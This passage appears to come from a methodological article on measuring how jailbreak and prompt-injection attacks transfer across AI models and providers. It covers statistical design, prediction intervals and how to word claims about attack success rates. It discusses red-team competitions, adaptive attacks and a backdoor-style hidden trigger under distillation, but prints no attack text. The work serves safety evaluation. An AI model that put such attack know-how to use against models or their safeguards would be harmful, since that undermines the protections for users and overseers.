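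To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran each one on every model that could handle it. Transfer depended heavily on which model the attack had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on 44% to 81% of tries against each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the same asymmetry and also finds that models from one provider, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, tend to share weaknesses.

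Many attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the model they had originally beaten, so these transfer rates should be compared with the rerun success rate rather than with 100%. For the Claude and GPT models, the rerun success rate was 50% or more. An attack that works half the time on its source model and 44% of the time on another is nearly as effective on the second model.

The overall transfer rates also include reruns on the source model. Opus 4.5's rate was 2.5%, or about 67 successes, and at least 22 of those came from the 44 attacks that had already succeeded against it. The rate for attacks from other models is therefore at most about 1.7%.

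### How reused attacks inflate transfer

In both competitions, participants could see that an attack had worked on one model and then try it on the others. This makes it hard to tell which model an attack was first developed against.

Suppose an attack developed on model A or model B works on the other model 20% of the time. Participants find 50 attacks that work on A and try them all on B, where 10 succeed. They also develop 10 new attacks that work on B. The organisers now list 20 successful attacks on B, and they rerun them on A to measure transfer. If an attack that has worked on a model always works on it again, the 10 reused attacks succeed, along with 2 of the 10 new ones. The measured transfer rate from B to A is 12 out of 20, or 60%, which is three times the true rate.

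The reused attacks work on both models. But a researcher with access to only one provider needs to know how often an attack developed on B alone would work on A, and the 60% figure doesn't measure that.

Reuse could also explain some of the asymmetry between strong and weak models. If participants refined an attack on weaker models until it worked on Opus 4.5, it would work on those weaker models too. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of adaptation may have inflated transfer, but they can't measure by how much.

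Participants seem to have reused attacks often. In the later competition, one participant submitted all 63 attacks in the largest group of near-duplicates, which worked across nine models and 21 scenarios. The organisers removed exact duplicates only when they targeted the same model in the same scenario, so one person's template could count many times. In the earlier competition, the organisers added OpenAI's o3 late and warn that this may have raised the success rate of attacks on it. One likely reason is that participants already knew what worked on the other models.

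Models that weren't in the competition give a cleaner test, because no participant could have adapted an attack to them. Dziemian and colleagues added Gemini 3 Pro afterwards, and 16% of the selected attacks worked on it, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Organisers can also reduce the problem by assigning each participant to one model at random, recording where each template first succeeded, and counting each template only once.

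Gray Swan's later Frontier Hazard Tracker shows how quickly a ranking of providers can go out of date. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The tests differ from those in the competition, where Gemini 2.5 Pro came last, but anyone who concluded from that result that Google's models are generally weak against prompt injection would now have to reconsider. FAR.AI plans to update its July figures after each major release because they could become outdated in the same way.

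### Equal attacks or equal effort

Using a fixed set of attacks makes clear what the comparison involved. Each model faces the same test, a later team can repeat it on a new model, and a provider can't complain that the testers tried harder against its product. A fixed set is also useful for checking whether a model meets a minimum standard, since a provider has little excuse for not blocking public techniques that other providers already block.

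A fixed set of prompts reveals less as models get more robust. It can show that Gemini 3.1 Pro is easier to jailbreak than Fable 5, but it can't rank Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both scored zero. It also tends to understate the risk from a determined attacker, who won't stop after 1,500 prepared prompts. And if the testers publish the set, providers can train their models on it without making them any safer against new attacks.

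Adaptive testing is closer to what an attacker would do, but equal effort is hard to define. With a budget of $1,000 per model, a team could make 100,000 attempts on a model that costs 1 cent per attempt but 20,000 on one that costs 5 cents. Equal spending is better for estimating an attacker's costs, while equal attempts are better for comparing how well the models resist. Even with equal attempts, though, an attacker learns less per attempt from a model that returns only stock refusals.

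Human effort is harder still to equalise. A red-teamer who has attacked one model will have better ideas for attacking the next. A team can offset this by varying the order in which people attack the models, but it then needs several skilled attackers, each with enough time to test every model. An automated attacker avoids the learning problem if it starts afresh on each model, but its developers may have tuned it on one provider's model, and that model would then get a harder test.

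A team can measure how much effort the first successful jailbreak takes, instead of fixing the effort and counting successes. Davies reports that the UK AI Security Institute's experts have jailbroken every system they tested, but that the time needed on some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. This measure can distinguish between two models that both score zero on fixed attacks. But the result depends on who does the work, and one lucky expert can make a strong model look weak.

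For most comparisons, the practical solution is to run a fixed set of attacks on every model, with screening to keep the cost down, and then spend the same budget on adaptive attacks against each model. The team should report the two sets of results separately. If it can run adaptive attacks on only some of the models, it should choose those that resisted the fixed attacks, and it shouldn't rank their adaptive success rates against the other models' success rates on the fixed set.

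## Choosing how many models to test and wording the claim

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco's tree search succeeded against Fable 5 on 393 of 7,826 requests, or 5.02%. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate for requests like these is probably between about 4.5% and 5.5%. Testing four times as many requests would have halved the width of that range, but no number of requests to Fable 5 could show how often the same attack works on a model from Google or OpenAI.

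### Why more requests can't replace more providers

Linguists and psychologists know a version of this problem as the fixed-effect fallacy. In 1973, Clark described experimenters who tested people on a few words and then drew conclusions about language in general, although other words might have given a different result. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) describes the fallacy as "simply assuming that certain details don't matter when in fact they do". The usual remedy, according to *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), is a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much the results vary from one set of materials to another. The results of a jailbreak study can also depend on the choice of provider.

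Suppose a team wants to estimate the average ASR across providers. It tests $k$ providers, $m$ models from each, and $n$ requests on each model. The variance of its average is:

$$\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\omega^2}{km} + \frac{p(1-p)}{kmn}$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation between providers, roughly how far a typical provider's average success rate lies from the average for all providers. The standard deviation between models from the same provider is $\omega$. The overall success rate is $p$, and $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a single success-or-failure result. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error.

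Extra requests reduce only the part of the variance that comes from sampling requests, whereas extra providers reduce all of it. Suppose the team can afford 12,000 responses, $\tau$ is 10 percentage points, $\omega$ is 5 points and $p$ is 0.2:

| Design | Requests per model | Variance from providers | Variance from models | Variance from requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider, three models | 4,000 | 100 | 8.3 | 0.13 | 10.4 points |
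| Four providers, three models each | 1,000 | 25 | 2.1 | 0.13 | 5.2 points |
| Six providers, one model each | 2,000 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 0.13 | 4.6 points |

A team that tested three models from one provider could send each a million requests and still have a standard error of 10.4 points. It couldn't tell that the error was so large, because it would have no data on how providers differ. If it calculated the error from its requests alone, it would report about 0.4 points.

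The team can estimate the differences between providers with either the four-provider or the six-provider design. With only one model from each provider, though, it can't separate $\tau$ from $\omega$ and gets a combined figure of about 11.2 points. That figure is enough to predict the result for one model from a new provider, but not to tell whether the provider or the particular model explains the difference.

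The formula treats each model's requests as a separate sample. Giving every model the same requests is better for comparing them, but an unusually easy set will then raise all the rates together. Even if all twelve models in the four-provider design failed on exactly the same requests, the standard error would rise only from 5.2 to 5.4 points.

Real values of $\tau$ and $\omega$ depend on the attack. On the attacks that Franco ran against all three Anthropic models, the models' rates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, although the change of attacker may have caused some of that variation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* provides a more controlled estimate, using 150 small models. Its researchers pretrained three models on each of 25 collections of training data, changing only the random seed. They then gave each model the same safety training twice,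 with the examples in a different order each time.

The training data accounted for 49% of the variance in the models' average vulnerability, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%. A single model's rate typically differed by 3.4 points from the average for its collection of training data, about as much as those averages differed from each other. When the researchers compared two collections using one model from each, they ranked them incorrectly 23.4% of the time. Using three pretraining runs per collection reduced the error in each average to 2.0 points.

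These models have only a billion parameters, and the experiment compared datasets rather than companies. But it shows that chance in training can produce differences large enough to mislead a comparison. A team that wants to say provider A is safer than provider B therefore needs to test several models from each. If it only wants an average across providers, it should normally put the same effort into testing more providers, unless getting access to a new one is much harder than adding a second model from one it already tests.

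### Predicting the rate for an untested provider

Readers often want to know what would happen with a provider that the team didn't test. A prediction interval gives a range for that provider's rate:

$$\text{mean} \pm t \cdot s \cdot \sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}$$

The mean and the standard deviation $s$ come from the rates of the $k$ tested providers. The factor $t$ comes from Student's t distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, and it is larger for small $k$ because a few rates give a poor estimate of the spread. Under the square root, 1 represents the new provider's own distance from the mean and $1/k$ the uncertainty in the mean itself. For a 95% interval, the team multiplies $s$ by:

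| Providers tested | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of $s$ | 15.6 | 4.97 | 3.56 | 2.78 | 2.37 |

Moving from two providers to four cuts the multiplier by more than three quarters, while moving from four to ten cuts it by only a third. With a single provider, $s$ is undefined, so there is no interval.

Suppose the ASRs for four providers are 4%, 8%, 12% and 24%. Their mean is 12% and $s$ is 8.6 points, so the interval runs from −19% to 43%, even though a success rate can't be negative. The formula assumes a normal distribution, which is symmetrical, but rates near zero have much more room to rise than to fall. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* warns that this assumption always matters for predictions, so it is worth choosing a scale on which it is more plausible.

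The usual choice for a rate is the logit, the logarithm of the odds:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large as a rise from 20% to 34%, since both roughly double the odds. The team converts each provider's rate to a logit, calculates the interval, and converts the ends back to percentages. The four rates give an interval from 0.5% to 70%, centred on 10%. The interval is very wide because there are only four rates and the largest is six times the smallest. With ten providers and the same spread in the logits, it would run from about 1.5% to 45%.

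A rate of exactly zero has no logit. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to each provider's counts. A mixed-effects logistic regression avoids the problem because it uses the raw counts, but it won't be reliable with only a few providers either.

Another simple check doesn't require a normal distribution. If the new provider is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, the chance that its rate falls between the lowest and highest tested rates is $(k-1)/(k+1)$. That is 33% for two providers, 60% for four and 82% for ten. A team would need 39 providers to reach 95%.

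*A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) proposed a version of this interval for combining medical studies. It used $k-2$ degrees of freedom as a compromise, because medical studies estimate their effects with different amounts of error. Using $k-2$ here would raise the multiplier for four providers to about 4.8 and give no interval for two. Using $k-1$ is reasonable if the team tests every provider with the same number of models and requests. The result then applies to a new provider tested in the same way.

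Even a correctly calculated prediction interval needs careful interpretation when $k$ is small. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated analyses of 3 to 100 studies. With few studies, the average coverage of the method of Higgins and colleagues differed from the stated 95%. Even when coverage did average 95%, it varied between intervals, with many covering nearly all the possible effects and others far fewer.

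For example, two providers with rates of 8.0% and 8.2% would give an interval on the ordinary scale from about 6% to 10%. This interval looks precise, but the two rates could easily be close by chance.

### Are the tested providers a sample?

Teams don't pick providers at random; they test the companies that are best known, that they can afford, or whose terms they can accept. Medical researchers don't choose their studies at random either, and Higgins and colleagues argue that the method doesn't require it. The method requires *exchangeability*, which means that before seeing the results, the researcher expects the rates to be similar but not identical and has no reason to expect any particular one to be higher.

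This condition is easier to meet than random sampling, but it can still fail. After FAR.AI's results, for instance, most researchers would have an opinion about whether Grok or Claude is easier to jailbreak. A team can handle a known difference by grouping the providers, perhaps by whether their filters reject plain harmful requests, and making a prediction within each group. But splitting four providers into two pairs raises the multiplier from 3.56 to 15.6. A small study may do better to keep all four together and say what kind of provider its prediction applies to. Rates from four large American companies, for example, are weak evidence about a start-up with no safety team.

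The opposite objection is that a team may have tested every provider it cares about. If a hospital can buy from only four companies and tests all four, it has a census, so it doesn't need to predict results for untested providers. The differences between providers are then part of the result and don't add to its error. In the earlier example, the standard error for four providers with three models each would fall from 5.2 points to 1.5. If each company also sold only those three models, it would fall to about 0.4.

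Treating the models as fixed and only the requests as a sample makes sense for a census. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes this kind of analysis, including a correction for multiple comparisons, and applies it to six models on an academic test. The correction matters because six models make 15 pairs, and testing each pair separately at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false difference more than a third of the time, even if all six were equally good. In this example, the analysis changed which claims about the ranking a reader should believe.

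A census soon goes out of date, though. Fable 5.1 did much worse than Fable 5 on Franco's matched attacks, so even a complete survey of Anthropic's models would have needed repeating within months. A claim about "language models" also normally includes versions that don't exist yet, which no census can cover.

### How independent are the providers?

Companies train on much of the same public text, and some train on other companies' outputs. If this makes their models vulnerable to the same attacks, testing four providers provides less information than testing four unrelated ones. Suppose every pair of providers' rates has a correlation of $\rho$ (rho). For estimating the average, $k$ providers are then worth this many independent ones:

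$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.3, testing four providers gives as much evidence as testing about 2.1 independent ones, and testing eight gives as much as testing about 2.6. Adding more providers can't raise the equivalent number above about 3.3.

Correlated rates can still predict an untested provider's rate well if that provider has the same influences as the tested ones. The prediction is less reliable when the tested providers share something the new one doesn't. For instance, if three of the four trained on the fourth's outputs, their rates may be unusually close together, which would make the interval too narrow for a provider that trained its model independently.

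There is good evidence that models make similar mistakes on ordinary questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer can mislead any model.

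Different models also give harmful answers to some of the same prompts. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on about 6,000 prompts, roughly half of them harmful requests or injections. Of these prompts, 509 drew a harmful response from at least one model, including 159 that drew one from only one model and 18 that drew one from all seven.

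The overlap was strongest within a model family. At least 61 prompts made all three Gemma models fail, including 43 that made none of the Llama or Qwen models fail. If the Gemma models had failed independently at their measured rates, about one prompt would have made all three fail, or about four if only the prompts labelled malicious could cause a failure.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports similar overlap at a higher success rate. The paper tested 480 prompts on three models and found an overall ASR of 64.8%. If failures had been independent across models, at most 27% of the prompts would have worked on all three, but 41.7% did.

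These results concern which prompts work, not whether two providers' overall rates are high or low together, so they can't be used as values of $\rho$. Some requests are milder than others, and that alone makes models fail on the same ones. A team should try several values of $\rho$ to see whether its conclusion changes.

Shared training data may also matter less than it seems. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, success rates on individual prompts had an average correlation of 0.984 between models built on the same pretraining run, 0.811 between models from separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models trained on different data. Sharing a pretraining run therefore raised the correlation much more than sharing only the data. However, all the models compared had the same safety training, which could explain why even those trained on different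 data were so similar.

Training on another model's outputs, called distillation, could create a closer link. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse. If the accusations are true, a study that tests Claude and a model from one of the accused companies may include fewer independent providers than it lists.

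Distillation doesn't copy every behavior. It made jailbreaks transfer better in the experiment by Angell and colleagues, but *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that a hidden trigger that made one model refuse almost every time had little effect on models trained on that model's text. The trigger had more effect when the new model learned from the original's token probabilities. Anthropic also argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so their ASRs could be very different.

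Some evidence suggests that having the same developer is not the main reason models share weaknesses. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) maps the kinds of prompt that broke each of five models and measures how much the maps overlap, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical maps). The three Anthropic models overlapped by 0.48 to 0.55 with each other and by 0.53 to 0.56 with models from Meta and Mistral. The largest overlap, 0.69, was between the Meta and Mistral models.

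Measures of similarity also need a sensible baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines a claim that language models are all converging on the same ideas, and attributes much of the apparent convergence to the models answering the same prompt.

Newer models may be less independent of each other than older ones. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) tested which sentences models pick out of web documents and found agreement of 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) also found more agreement between newer models from different providers when they score texts, but in one comparison the correlation was only 0.61. Neither study tested jailbreaks. They give a reason to check for growing dependence, but not to assume that one provider's model can represent the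 rest.

### A procedure for a small budget

A team with little money can do most of its work on open-weight models and save the proprietary ones for a final test. It should develop its attacks on open-weight models from at least two families, to avoid fitting them too closely to one, and include more than one attack in the final test. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compared models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on the other in only 27% of pairs. Even when one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order was reversed on the other about a quarter of the time.

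Next, the team freezes the attack and the judge. Freezing a static attack means fixing its text, while freezing an adaptive one means fixing the attacker model, its instructions, the number of attempts and the stopping rule. Franco's comparison of Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret because the attacker was not frozen and improved between the two tests. An open-weight judge is easier to freeze, since no provider can retire it, but the team should still check a sample of its verdicts on each new model.

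Before testing any proprietary model, the team should write down its prediction and the result that would count against it, so that it can't decide afterwards that a disappointing result was the one it expected. For example, the team might predict that the attack will raise the ASR by at least 5 points over the plain requests. Chang, Kuo and colleagues, who trained the 150 small models, fixed their predictions and how they would interpret the results before each experiment.

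The team then runs the frozen attack on a provider whose models it didn't use in any role during development, including attacker or judge. It can do this only once per provider. If the team improves the attack after seeing the results, that provider has become part of the development, and the team needs a new provider to test the improved version.

A few hundred requests per model are usually enough for this test. At an ASR of 20%, 500 requests give a sampling error of about ±3.5 percentage points. Testing four models on 500 requests each, once with the attack and once without, requires 4,000 responses. At the earlier example's price of 2.6 cents per response, that comes to about $104, excluding the cost of judging.

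Leftover money is better spent on adding another provider than on more requests. With the earlier values of $\tau$ and $\omega$, doubling the attack requests from 500 to 1,000 on one model from each of four providers reduces the standard error only from 5.66 to 5.63 points. Spreading the original 2,000 attack requests over five providers instead of four reduces it to 5.08 points.

Finally, the team reports each model separately, with the number of successes and requests, the baseline, the dates and the settings, because an average can hide how much the models differ. Higgins and colleagues illustrate this with eight medical trials that agreed closely and a set of 80 invented studies that had the same mean and standard error but disagreed widely.

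### Wording the claim

The sample wordings below describe an invented attack that a team developed on open-weight models and then froze. With one proprietary provider, the team can report what happened and say what it doesn't know:

> "The attack succeeded on 100 of 500 requests to model A1 in October 2026 (20%, 95% confidence interval 17% to 24%). Without the attack, A1 complied with 3% of the same requests. We tested no other proprietary provider, so we don't know whether the attack works on other companies' models."

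With two providers, it can claim that the attack isn't limited to one company's models, but it still can't give a useful range for others:

> "The same attack succeeded on 20% of requests to A1 and 6% of requests to B1, compared with 3% and 1% without it. It therefore works on at least one model from each of two providers. Two providers are too few to estimate how well it would work on a third."

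With four providers, it can give a range, provided it also states the assumption behind it. The rates here are the four from the earlier example:

> "We tested the same attack on one model from each of four providers. It succeeded on 4%, 8%, 12% and 24% of requests, and on all four models it succeeded more often than the plain requests. If another provider's model is broadly similar to these, we predict a success rate between 0.5% and 70% (95% prediction interval). We can't tell how much of the variation comes from the providers and how much from the particular models."

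Even if the attack succeeds on all four models, the paper shouldn't claim without qualification that it "works on frontier models". If the attack failed on half of all providers' models, four chosen at random would still all be vulnerable one time in sixteen. The abstract should give the number of providers tested and the range of success rates, since many readers won't read the list of limitations.
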